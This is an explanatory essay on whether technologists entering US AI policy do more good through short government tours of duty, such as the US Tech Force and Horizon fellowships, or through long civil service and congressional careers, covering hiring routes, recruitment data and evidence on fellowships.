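# Short government tours of duty versus long civil service careers in AI policy

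## Kinds of government appointment open to technologists

In the United States, technologists who want to work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy can enter government in two ways. They can take a tour of duty, a government post for a fixed period, usually one or two years, with no promise of a permanent job. Or they can build a career in government, either on the staff of Congress or as career civil servants, permanent employees who normally stay when the administration changes. Career advisers, fellowship organisers and critics of outside money in government disagree about which path does more good. The question has become more practical since federal agencies began a drive to recruit AI specialists in 2023. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, added to its relevance by announcing the US Tech Force, a large programme of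 short stints.

A machine-learning engineer who leaves a software company for a government agency can return to industry after two years or stay and accept slow promotion and lower pay. The Executive Office of the President conceded in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) that for technical roles the government "cannot match private sector compensation". Along with the length of stay, the type of appointment determines who pays the engineer's salary, who directs the work, how the engineer is hired and whether a job is available at the end.

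### Posts on the government's own payroll

Most federal civilian hiring goes through the competitive service, where applicants compete against the general public. Hiring usually takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, and a security clearance can take another two to six months or more. A career civil servant in such a post is paid by the agency, reports to its managers and serves without an end date.

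An executive order of 3 June 2026 weakened job protection for some career officials closest to policy by moving their posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. The category covers posts of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character", according to a memorandum from OPM's director (Kupor (2026), *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*). The order applies to roughly 8,000 posts, far fewer than the 50,000 that OPM first estimated, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Miami Herald reported that these include senior staff who oversee AI. People in these posts serve at will and lose the usual appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to a template notice from OPM. Unlike political appointees, they are not expected to support the president personally or to leave at the end of the term, FEDweek notes.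 But an engineer who spends fifteen years rising to a post with influence over AI policy may then have much weaker job protection than career civil servants usually have.

An administration chooses its political appointees, who serve at its pleasure and usually leave when it does. In its guide *AI policy in the US government*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates political appointments as generally more influential than civil service posts, because appointees set direction while civil servants mostly carry it out. However, political appointments almost always require ties to the party in the White House.

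In Congress, a member's personal office handles constituents' problems and a range of policy areas, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting of bills. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026), each House member decides the terms of employment for the office's staff and may employ up to eighteen permanent staff and four others, such as part-time or temporary workers. On a committee, the chair has that authority, within a staff ceiling that the Speaker sets. These jobs are nearly always partisan, and a lost election or a new chair can end them, so a long career on Capitol Hill usually consists of several jobs under different bosses.

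An agency can also hire the engineer for a fixed term, often through Schedule A. This hiring authority lets agencies fill certain posts without the usual competitive procedure, including the slow rating and ranking of every applicant. The engineer is a federal employee like any other until the term ends. Their options after that depend largely on noncompetitive eligibility, a status that lets an agency hire someone into a permanent job without making them compete against public applicants. According to LawAI, Peace Corps alumni commonly have this status, which typically lasts one to three years. Someone without it who wants a permanent competitive-service job normally has to apply alongside everyone else.

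### Details, IPA assignments and fellowships

In the remaining routes, a government office borrows someone from another employer. A detail is a temporary assignment to another office while the person stays on the home employer's payroll. Agencies routinely lend staff to one another, and HHS, the federal health department, cites regulations and legal opinions that govern the practice. A detail is rarely a way into government for an outsider, since it normally requires already having a government job.

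Details to Congress have tighter rules. A House committee may borrow agency staff only with written approval, and for up to twelve months or until the end of the two-year Congress, whichever comes first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023). Detailees may not exceed 10% of the committee's permanent staff ceiling. House members may not take detailees into their personal offices, because federal law authorises details to committees but has no comparable provision for personal staffs, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). In the Senate, a detailee must sign an agreement to follow the chamber's code of conduct before the Rules Committee approves the detail, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*.

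It is less settled than the handbooks suggest who pays for such a loan. House rules do not require a committee to reimburse the agency, but Justice Department lawyers have advised that unreimbursed details to Congress raise "sufficiently serious legal questions" that agencies should not generally authorise them, because an agency may spend its money only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. Even so, Mills and Selin (2017) found that the number of detailees on congressional committees had risen by more than 300% over two decades, while committee staff fell by 35% in the House and 15% in the Senate. Many detailees were mid-career civil servants whom committees wanted for their knowledge of how an agency works.

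An IPA assignment temporarily brings an outsider into a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, so an eligible outside body can pay the salary of someone who works in a federal office. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended by up to two more. The assignee either stays an employee of the home organisation, on detail to the agency, or receives a temporary federal appointment. In both cases, federal conflict-of-interest law applies, and the assignee can lead projects but cannot appraise or discipline staff.

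*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits eligibility to state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, associations of state or local governments and officials, and nonprofits whose principal functions include offering advice, research or similar services to governments or universities. Private companies are not eligible, so the engineer in the example would first have to move to an eligible employer and work there for at least 90 days in a career position. The listed host bodies include the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but no House or Senate offices, although OPM may add similar legislative agencies.

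OPM's guidance page, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent appointments and rules out using the programme "to facilitate career changes". The written agreement should guarantee that assignees can return to their old job or a comparable one.

In an outside-funded fellowship, a sponsor pays the fellow and a government office directs the work. Agencies can host such fellows through IPA assignments. Congress has its own rules and treats the fellowship as education for the fellow. In an example from the House Ethics Committee, a pharmaceutical company keeps paying one of its scientists while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept this arrangement provided she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The Senate Ethics Committee bars fellows from working on issues related to an outside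 funder's interests. If a fellow stays longer than four weeks, the supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Length | Way in | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career civil servant | Agency | Agency managers | No end date | Usually open competition | Retirement, resignation or dismissal |
| Political appointee | Agency or White House office | The administration | At the administration's pleasure | White House selection | Usually leaves with the administration |
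| Personal office staff | Congress | The member | At the member's discretion | The member hires | Looks for another office or leaves |
| Committee staff | Congress | Committee leadership | At the leadership's discretion | The committee hires | Looks for another office or leaves |
| Fixed-term hire | Agency | Agency managers | Often one or two years, sometimes four | Schedule A or another term authority | Leaves or applies for a permanent job |
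| Detail | Home employer, sometimes with reimbursement | Host office | Up to a year on a House committee; varies elsewhere | Agreement between the two offices | Returns to the home employer |
| IPA assignment | Home employer, host agency or both | Host agency | Up to two years, plus two | Written agreement, after 90 days with an eligible employer | Returns to the home employer |
| Outside-funded fellowship | Sponsor, sometimes with the host | Host office | Usually one or two years | Sponsor selects, host accepts | Leaves or finds a government job |

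The well-known programmes mostly recruit people into one of these routes, and a programme's name is a poor guide to the fellow's legal status. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, formally employed US Digital Corps fellows and then detailed them to partner agencies. The Federation of American Scientists uses existing federal hiring authorities for what its *People are Policy* calls a short-term "tour of service", and it funds some placements fully or in part.

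| Programme | Whom it places, and where | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Senior technologists in agencies | One year |
| US Digital Corps | Early-career technologists in agencies | Two years, with a permanent job intended afterwards |
| US Tech Force | Mainly early-career technologists in agencies, under Schedule A | One to two years |
| Horizon fellowship | Emerging-technology specialists in agencies, Congress and think tanks | Up to two years |
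| TechCongress | Technologists in congressional offices | About a year |
| AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships | Scientists and engineers in agencies and Congress | One year, sometimes renewable |
| FAS Impact Fellowship | Scientists and technologists in agencies | Short term |

### From the US Digital Service to the AI Talent Surge

The modern tour of duty for technologists grew out of the failure of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, at its launch in October 2013. Engineers from industry helped repair it. In 2014 the White House founded the US Digital Service to send small teams of engineers like these into agencies, and GSA founded 18F, an in-house consultancy that built software for agencies and helped them buy it. Both relied heavily on fixed-term appointments. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program is slightly older and has been part of GSA since 2013.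 Its 2026 class has 17 members at ten agencies, according to GSA.

AI became a recruiting priority in its own right in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and launched the National AI Talent Surge. The Executive Office of the President reported that agencies had hired more than 150 people into "AI and AI-enabling" roles by the end of March 2024, and that the special technology programmes expected to bring in 94 more by the summer. LawAI puts the total for the first year at around 250. There were plenty of applicants, with the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps receiving over 2,500 applications for such roles in two weeks. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people through the 2025 fiscal year and said they needed over 350 beyond that.

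Much of this hiring did not follow the tour-of-duty model, so the 250 hires were not 250 tours of duty. For technical jobs, OPM gave agencies direct-hire authority, which removes the rating and ranking of candidates and can be used for both permanent and temporary posts. About 30% of the job announcements used it, and the Department of Homeland Security relied on it to recruit a planned AI Corps of fifty. Schedule A had a smaller part. *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Ahuja, 2023), the OPM memorandum that set the terms, allowed Schedule A appointments of one year plus one more for staff who would carry out the order, but expressly excluded technical AI positions. The White House report of April 2024 gives a limit of four years instead. Not all the hires were engineers, because the "AI-enabling" category included lawyers,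 programme managers and recruiters.

### Building technology and making policy

The Talent Surge also recruited for two kinds of work. Some recruits would help agencies use AI by building, testing or buying systems, while others would help the government write and enforce rules about AI. An engineer might be qualified for both, but they proceed at different paces. GSA's examples of what its one-year fellows do include both.

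Building an AI tool to speed up permits for infrastructure projects could suit a short appointment. A good engineer can plausibly build a prototype in a year and test it with the staff who process the permits. If it works, the agency keeps it when the engineer leaves, but somebody has to maintain it.

The other is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which directs a federal agency to write rules on when companies must report cyberattacks. Congress passed it in March 2022. The agency published a proposed rule in 2024, and fellows in the 2026 class were still joining the effort to implement the act. Nobody on a two-year tour could have followed the law from passage to enforcement. Such delays matter if 80,000 Hours is right that implementation, including drafting and negotiation between agencies, is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas.

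A series of short-term specialists could manage the whole process if each left good records and a permanent official kept track of the work. A newcomer from industry may also understand current AI systems better than that official does. The older programmes, the US Digital Service and 18F, mainly delivered technology, and the Tech Force, in LawAI's reading, leans more towards modernising government systems than towards evaluating the risks of frontier AI models. Success at that kind of work, such as repairing a benefits website in eighteen months, is weak evidence about how long someone needs to stay to write a workable AI regulation.

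## The argument for short tours

The argument for short tours of duty has four premises:

1. Some skilled people will serve in government for two years but would never sign up for twenty.
2. Technical knowledge ages quickly once someone leaves industry.
3. Openings to shape policy are brief, and agencies need people at once.
4. People who leave take an understanding of government with them.

If these premises hold, an agency does better to fill some of its AI posts with a succession of specialists than to wait for career civil servants with the same skills. The argument depends most on premise 1, since without it an agency could hire the same people permanently. An engineer who takes a permanent job can still resign after two years.

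The US Tech Force is the main attempt to put this argument into practice. OPM launched it on 15 December 2025 with two-year terms and a goal of 1,000 people in the first cohort. OPM recruits and tests applicants, but each agency hires them through Schedule A, pays them from its own budget and chooses their projects, according to LawAI. Most recruits are early in their careers, which OPM director Scott Kupor defines as less than about five to seven years of work. They earn $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), while the older US Digital Corps started its Washington fellows on $86,000. About 40 companies help with training, and some lend managers who take leave from their jobs.

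The example projects in *Making Government Cool Again* (Kupor, 2025) include AI for defence, new software for the tax agency and reform of Medicare's systems. These are technology jobs, but the programme's hiring delays matter for policy staff too, because many of them go through the same personnel offices and security checks.

### Who would serve two years but not twenty

Kupor defended the two-year term before a House appropriations subcommittee on 25 March 2026. "I don't think young people actually think about 40 year careers," Kupor said, according to the transcript in the Office of Steny Hoyer's *The CFO of Our Country is Sending a Very Negative Message* (2026). Kupor said they think in small increments, which is why OPM chose two years. Those who finish the term may stay or move to the private sector. In the December essay, Kupor had complained that government recruiters sold stability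 and permanence, which imposed a "false choice" between a lifetime in the civil service and a lifetime in business. About 7% of federal employees are under 30, compared with about 22% of other workers.

Hoyer, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that federal workers had always accepted lower pay in exchange for stability, which the government had now undermined. If he is right, young engineers may be avoiding long federal careers because those careers no longer look safe, rather than because they dislike long careers.

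A 2025 Deloitte survey of more than 23,000 millennials and members of Generation Z gives Hoyer some support. FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people's approach to work* contrasted its results with Kupor's testimony. Stability was among the respondents' top three career goals, with 14% of each generation ranking it first, and Deloitte interpreted frequent job changes as partly a search for stability. But the respondents came from all over the world, so the survey is only a rough guide to the views of American engineers considering a federal job.

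Short service clearly attracts interest. The NobleReach Foundation, a nonprofit that helps recruit for Tech Force, received 250 applications for the 20 places in its first cohort, then 1,300 and 3,000 for later cohorts, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. Kupor (2026) told agency heads in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that by 2 June 2026 OPM had 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including Tech Force applicants, ready for agencies to hire.

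However, these numbers do not show that the short term was the attraction. Tech Force pays far more than most early-career federal jobs. In FedScoop's *Trump's Tech Force treads familiar ground for former government tech leaders*, Amy Paris, a former product manager at the US Digital Service, also pointed to a bad job market for young developers. To test premise 1 properly, OPM would have to offer similar candidates the same job with and without an end date, and count how many refused the permanent version.

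### Recent knowledge and long experience

The second premise is plausible for AI. An engineer who left industry in 2021 did so before ChatGPT existed. Kupor told FedScoop that agencies lacked people who understood modern software development or had a deep knowledge of AI "well before" the administration cut the workforce. This is an official's account of what agencies need, and it isn't evidence of how fast a specialist's knowledge goes out of date inside government.

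Even if technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, short tours are not the only remedy. LawAI proposes sending federal employees to technology companies for a year or two, then having them bring what they learned back to their agencies. Career civil servants could then keep their knowledge current without giving up their careers.

Tech Force's emphasis on youth also departs from how earlier programmes recruited. A former recruiter for the US Digital Service told FedScoop that the unit wanted people with "10-plus years of experience" and "battle wounds" from the private sector. Paris, who spent four years there, said that newcomers with only a couple of years in industry are less likely to succeed amid government's rules and bureaucracy. She said that mostly senior engineers had built Direct File, the free online tax-filing service.

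Kupor does not "buy for a second" the argument against early-career recruits. He thinks people with deep technical skills can learn how government works, and that a 22-year-old who performs at a senior level should receive senior pay. But a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants agencies were seeing lacked the experience and skills typical of their entry grade. It is too early to say who is right, because nearly nine in ten of the roughly 500 recruits working in November 2026 had started since June.

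The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Kupor is mostly talking about writing software, where a test can reveal much of a candidate's ability. Someone who advises on an AI rule also has to know which offices can block it and what the agency can legally do, and few people of any age learn that in industry.

### Learning time and continuity

Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, cited the steep learning curve as an objection to Tech Force in Barron's. An illustrative calculation shows roughly how much it could matter. Suppose an engineer who joins an agency to work on AI policy needs six months to learn the job and spends the last two months handing it over. A term of *T* months then leaves *T* − 8 productive months. The last column of the table covers five years in a single post, filled by consecutive terms of the same length.

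| Length of term | Productive months | Share of the term | Productive months over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 33% | 20 |
| 24 months | 16 | 67% | 40 |
| 60 months | 52 | 87% | 52 |

To match a colleague who stays for five years, engineers on two-year tours would have to achieve about 1.3 times as much in each productive month, and those on one-year tours 2.6 times as much. A ratio of 1.3 seems achievable for someone who knows current AI systems much better than the colleague does, but 2.6 would be hard to sustain. Most of the gain from lengthening a tour comes from extending it from one year to two.

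The calculation omits several factors. Its six-month and two-month figures are assumptions, and someone who has worked in the agency before might need only one month to settle in, leaving nine productive months in a one-year term. New arrivals also do some useful work while they learn. In an emergency, a person with a scarce skill may be worth more in the first week than a generalist is in a year, and if the post would otherwise be empty, four productive months are better than none. On the other hand, the last column assumes that each successor arrives on the day the predecessor leaves, which will seldom happen because federal hiring is slow.

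FedScoop reported that the two-year terms have also led some observers to doubt that the programme's effects will last. Much depends on which teams the recruits join. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that many would work in self-contained Tech Force teams, though some would join existing units. LawAI warns that such teams could become insular, since they report directly to the head of the agency. A team that works mostly on its own and leaves together after two years will not have taught the permanent staff much.

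The alternative is to mix the two groups, and some evidence suggests this can work. A November 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, described by MeriTalk, examined how the US Digital Service and the federal Medicaid agency helped four states renew people's health coverage. The researchers estimated that automated renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and procedural denials fell by 8.3 points, compared with other states. Although the study covered service delivery and did not compare short and long stays, the gains came from technologists working with an agency that already knew the programme.

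On continuity, Kupor says recruits are welcome to stay after their term. A House bill of November 2026 would give them a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). If Congress passed it, the programme would become less of a pure tour of duty.

### Brief openings and slow hiring

Agencies do have openings for AI experts. In mid-2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave AI work to many agencies. The Treasury, which had done very little on AI policy six months earlier, received a leading role in two new initiatives, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon fellowship. Horizon noted that some agencies with important tasks had only a handful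 of people working on AI, so one more expert could noticeably extend what an office could do. It told readers that the next six months might be among the best times to join.

Tech Force brought people in much more slowly than that. Kupor had hoped for 1,000 recruits, perhaps as early as the end of March 2026. By mid-April OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates. On 27 May the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, said that agencies had hired about 200 people, of whom about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). His target was 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 60 had started by some point in June and about 500, half the goal, by 17 November, eleven months into the programme.

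It was still about twice the AI Talent Surge's first-year total. Kupor said in November the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

A shortage of candidates does not explain the delay, given the 1,829 whom OPM had ready in June. Officials gave several other reasons:

- Personnel staff in the agencies were confused about which hiring rules applied. Laid-off federal employees usually get priority for open jobs, for instance, but not for these ones, Kupor told Nextgov/FCW.
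- Agencies were not used to choosing from a central list of candidates. The housing department was only reaching background checks in late May, after an overhaul of its hiring process.
- Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, named the time it takes to bring people on board as a major obstacle, FedScoop reported.
- Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote that veterans' preference, the priority that veterans get in federal hiring, had made recruitment difficult. The post led to a temporary spell on administrative leave.

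Pooled federal hiring has had similar trouble before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes agencies that asked for candidates and then hired slowly, or whose circumstances changed before they hired anyone.

This makes the third premise a weaker argument for short tours than it first appears. If an opening lasts six months and bringing in a specialist takes nine, only people already in government can use it. That favors career civil servants, provided some of them understand AI. Moynihan argued in Defense One (2025) that bringing in technologists has value, but that government needs them partly because of its own earlier cuts. It lost almost 20,000 technology workers in the 2025 downsizing, by Nextgov/FCW's count. Kupor disputes that the cuts fell on the kind of people Tech Force recruits.

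Two schemes from 2026 try to shorten the delay. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people full-time in executive branch offices to work on AI security, starting as soon as possible. Applications closed on 22 July. The regular Horizon fellowship helps people move into public service, but this one is for people who can contribute "from day one", according to the call for applications reposted in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn from $170,000 to over $200,000. Senior fellows typically have ten to fifteen or more years and start at $250,000. Unlike most Tech Force work, these placements include policy jobs.

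Horizon encourages people who have already worked in government to apply and prefers those who hold or have held a security clearance. A new clearance at the intelligence agencies can take a year or more. Former officials also need less time to learn the job, so a one-year stay makes more sense for them than for an engineer who has never worked in an agency. But these short tours depend partly on the training and clearances that former officials received during earlier, longer service.

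The other scheme is the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside AI experts whom the government would vet in advance and call on when needed. NSPM-11 directs OPM to set it up, and in mid-2026 Horizon described it as still forthcoming. The design is a sensible response to the hiring record because the vetting would happen before an emergency. Members could also keep working in industry between calls, which would help keep their knowledge current. But unless OPM adds training or regular exercises, a reservist who has never worked in the office that calls them up would have to learn during a crisis how that office makes decisions.

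### What people take with them when they leave

Kupor expects departures to help the government recruit, because more young engineers will apply if companies value what Tech Force alumni learned. This "flywheel", as Kupor calls it, could improve recruitment even if the alumni learned nothing about policy.

Mathias Rechtzigel, who worked for both the US Digital Service and the Digital Corps, comes closer to the fourth premise. He told FedScoop that many US Digital Service alumni went back to the private sector with knowledge of government, and that he uses his own understanding of the executive branch at a start-up that works with low-income people. He added that some alumni return to industry to make a lot of money and others to improve things for groups of people. The public benefits from their knowledge only in some of these cases.

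Geoffrey Irving, the departing chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a fuller first-person account in *Reflections on AISI*. AISI is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Irving left the AI company DeepMind to join AISI as a research director in April 2024, and is leaving after about two years for family reasons. He was a senior hire and does not describe the post as fixed-term, but he stayed about as long as a Tech Force recruit would.

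Within days of arriving, Irving was advising on the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. The learning-time calculation doesn't account for work like this. The government needed someone who knew the subject to help finish a document, and six months' familiarity with Whitehall would have added little.

Other parts of the account favour a longer stay. At first about 80% of Irving's technical advisory work was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but by the end about 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams. He also found that bureaucratic friction eased over time, because teams that produced results won more freedom to work in their own way. Newcomers to an institution like this benefit from the trust that earlier staff have built, and people who all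 left after a year would have little chance to build it.

The two years also led him to think that he had underrated independent safety research. He had assumed that most of the work he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He writes that some work is still easiest to do there, such as research that needs full access to the internals of the most advanced models. This qualifies the claim that technical knowledge goes out of date outside industry, because a specialist can do current research in government if the institution is set up for it, as AISI is, though most agencies are not.

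Irving plans to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and will stay on as an adviser to AISI. The institute therefore keeps some of his help, and a new research organisation gets a founder who knows how governments use technical advice. This is the best outcome an advocate of short tours could hope for, but it depended a lot on his seniority and on what he chose to do next.

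## The argument for lasting careers, and fellowships as a way in

Advocates of long careers argue that influencing AI policy requires trust and knowledge that take years to build. Ministers, legislators and agency heads have little time to study AI, so they rely on people they trust and on people who know which offices must agree to a plan and what the law allows. Putting a policy into effect also takes longer than any tour of duty. The rule on reporting cyberattacks, for example, is still unfinished. The argument assumes that career posts are secure enough for people to stay until what they have learned becomes useful.

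The claims about trust and time are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is testimony. The claim about security was much easier to defend before 2025.

### Seniority and the slow climb

80,000 Hours gives relationships as much weight as expertise, because policymakers "rely heavily on people they trust to help them develop views". It adds that people learn much of their institutional knowledge on the job.

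80,000 Hours' guide *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised in 2023 and since replaced) drew on conversations with federal employees. Most of the mid-level and senior staff could describe a time they had done a lot of good, more often than not by helping to stop a harmful policy. Long service helps with that sort of work, since someone has to recognise the problem in time and know whom to tell. But 80,000 Hours could not check the stories, and people who have stayed in government for years have some motive to believe that staying was worthwhile.

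Some evidence also suggests that services slow down when experienced staff leave. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) shrank by 29% in 2025. FedScoop reported that people who deal with the department blamed slower service on "fewer HUD staff with technical knowledge". HUD had also cut its IT contracts heavily, which may be part of the reason, and the complaint concerned services rather than AI policy.

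The drawback of a long career is that much of the influence comes late. In its 2023 revision, 80,000 Hours used a very simple model to estimate that a Washington civil servant would spend, on average, 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers. Over a 35-year career, that is about two years, the length of one tour of duty. Most people never reach that tier, while a few stay in it for a long time. 80,000 Hours guessed that its own readers would do better than average.

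80,000 Hours currently considers senior civil service roles valuable but generally advises against starting an AI policy career in a junior one, because promotion to a senior role usually takes a long time. It makes exceptions for people with a lot of relevant outside experience and for those who are already fairly senior civil servants. For newcomers, it recommends fellowships, which it ranks "among the best entryways into policy work".

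The career ladder in Congress is shorter and less stable. 80,000 Hours describes a common path from the personal office of a member who is active on AI to a committee job. Many people who spend their careers in government also work for a time at RAND or another research contractor, for instance while their party is out of power. A lasting career in AI policy can therefore include several employers, but unlike someone on a tour of duty, the person keeps returning to government.

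Early in 2025 a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked 80,000 Hours whether to stay. The official held no leadership position, had doubted their own effectiveness even before the new administration arrived, and was considering a move to the agriculture department. The adviser replied in *Ask a career advisor* that staying "could be worth it", because few people in government understood AI and its risks, and the shortage might get worse. The adviser was less keen on the agriculture department, where the official's experience would count for less, and suggested think tanks and nonprofits if the job became unsustainable. This advice is for someone who has already made the effort to get into government, so it is consistent with telling a graduate not to start in the same kind of post.

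### Horizon's aim and its 90% figure

Horizon treats its regular fellowship as the start of a public service career. Remco Zwetsloot, its executive director, argues that government needs permanent in-house AI expertise. Horizon therefore sets fellows' pay to avoid attracting people who would refuse a government salary. This is sensible, because a fellow who would have to take a large pay cut for a permanent government job has a strong reason to leave. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship pays much more, so it makes more sense as a way to bring in experienced people quickly than as a way to start careers.

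Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles. That would include think-tank researchers as well as officials who write export rules, so the figure doesn't measure how many alumni supply the in-house expertise that Zwetsloot wants. It also doesn't measure how many are still in those roles five years later.

A bigger problem is that the figure has no comparison group. Horizon picks people who already want to work on policy and are good enough to win a competitive place. The 90% figure is compatible with 60 in every 100 of them finding such jobs without the fellowship, in which case it changed about 30 careers, which would still be a good result. It is also compatible with 85 finding them anyway, in which case the fellowship changed about five.

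### Fellows against finalists

The best available comparison comes from other programmes. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, a study from Harvard's People Lab, asked whether a public sector fellowship makes a government career more likely. They followed 17 cohorts of applicants to four American programmes:

- the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a federal scheme for people with advanced degrees
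- Govern For America, which places recent graduates in state governments
- Foster America, which works on child welfare
- the Public Rights Project, which places lawyers in state and local government

None of these is an AI programme. The sample contained 2,141 people and 31,153 yearly observations, or between 14 and 15 per person. The job histories came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles, and ran from ten years before each application to up to nine years after.

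The researchers compared fellows with finalists, people who reached the last stage of selection but did not get an offer or a placement. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed:

*effect = (fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before)*

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of each group worked in government before the fellowship, and that the share rose to 75% among fellows and 45% among finalists. The fellows' share rose by 55 percentage points and the finalists' by 25, so the estimated effect of the fellowship is 30 points. Subtracting the finalists' gain removes the increase that keen applicants would have seen anyway, if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

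The actual estimate was also 30 points. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were that much more likely than finalists to hold a federal, state or local government job. The gap then narrowed but remained statistically significant for at least eight years from the start of the fellowship, so for a two-year programme the effect lasted at least six years after the programme ended. Linos and colleagues found no evidence that fellows were more likely to have a job of any kind or less likely to be studying. Finalists were instead 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector.

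Even so, 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. Many motivated people get in without a fellowship, and a programme that counts every alumnus in government as its own achievement will overstate its effect. (Nobody should subtract the 57% from Horizon's 90%, since it covers a longer period and counts only government jobs.)

The study is much stronger evidence than an alumni count, but it is not an experiment. If selectors or agencies picked the candidates whose interest in government was growing fastest, its estimate of the fellowship's effect would include some of that growth. It also measures employment rather than influence, so a former fellow in an unrelated city job counts the same as one who drafts federal regulations.

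It is unclear how well the result applies to AI. A machine-learning engineer usually has better-paid alternatives than a child-welfare specialist, which could make the effect smaller. But someone from a software company may know less about how to get a federal job without help, and so gain more from a fellowship.

### Turning a fellowship into a job

The study could not identify why fellows stay. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos argued that the main barrier to government work may be access rather than motivation. Fellowships let people apply once for many posts, give them a group of peers and carry some prestige. Some also let the host agency hire a fellow directly at the end. If direct hiring explains much of why fellows stay, a programme without it will keep fewer of them, however committed they are.

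The rules on conversion, the move from a temporary post or fellowship into a permanent government job, therefore matter a lot. Conversion was an aim of the US Digital Corps from early on. A Federation of American Scientists (2020) proposal for such a corps would have let fellows compete for "accelerated entry" into regular federal service after two years. GSA was the fellows' formal employer, as LawAI notes, so a fellow who wanted to stay with a partner agency would normally need that agency to find a post and fund the salary. The corps graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Kupor told the graduates that "this government has starved for talent".

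Finalists in the Presidential Management Fellows Program had passed a demanding selection process, but each still needed an agency to hire them, and some never got a post. The Trump administration has since dismantled the programme. *S. 1768* (2025), a bill sponsored by Senator Andy Kim, would write it into law and includes a section on conversion to the competitive service. A House bill, H.R. 6700, would let fellows move between agencies without a break in service and convert to fixed-term or permanent posts, according to a summary on Congress.wiki. The summary also lists drawbacks, including higher costs and limits on some fellows' appeal rights.

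LawAI proposes giving Tech Force recruits noncompetitive eligibility for permanent jobs. A bill from Representative Gerry Connolly would have given interns the same eligibility after a year of federal service, Federal News Network reported. Noncompetitive eligibility is cheap and flexible, but it only permits an agency to hire someone. The agency still needs a vacancy and the money to fill it, and the manager can choose another candidate.

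The House bill of November 2026 on permanent jobs for technology fellows comes from James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who wants it to "open the door" to longer service, according to Newhouse. An easier path to a permanent job would help most with recruits who find during their two years that they want to stay. It would do less for those who leave over pay, and its effect on policy specialists would depend largely on whether the bill counts them as technology fellows.

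### How secure is a career post?

Walkinshaw has sharply criticized the workforce cuts that came before Tech Force. Hundreds of thousands of employees left the government in 2025, including AI and technology specialists, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025). GSA closed 18F that March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). In his office's *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*, he said that "critical institutional knowledge was lost".

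The government also dismissed many probationary employees. New federal staff usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, with few rights of appeal. FedScoop, citing WIRED, noted that Presidential Innovation Fellows were among the probationary and short-term workers dismissed in February 2025. Senators Mark Warner and Chris Van Hollen responded with a bill that would let reinstated employees avoid restarting their probation, according to Barnabi's *Mark Warner introduces legislation to protect future of federal workforce*. The firings show that a permanent appointment offers little protection in its first years, when a newcomer has the least influence. They do not show that a tour of duty is safer than a career, since short-term workers were dismissed too.

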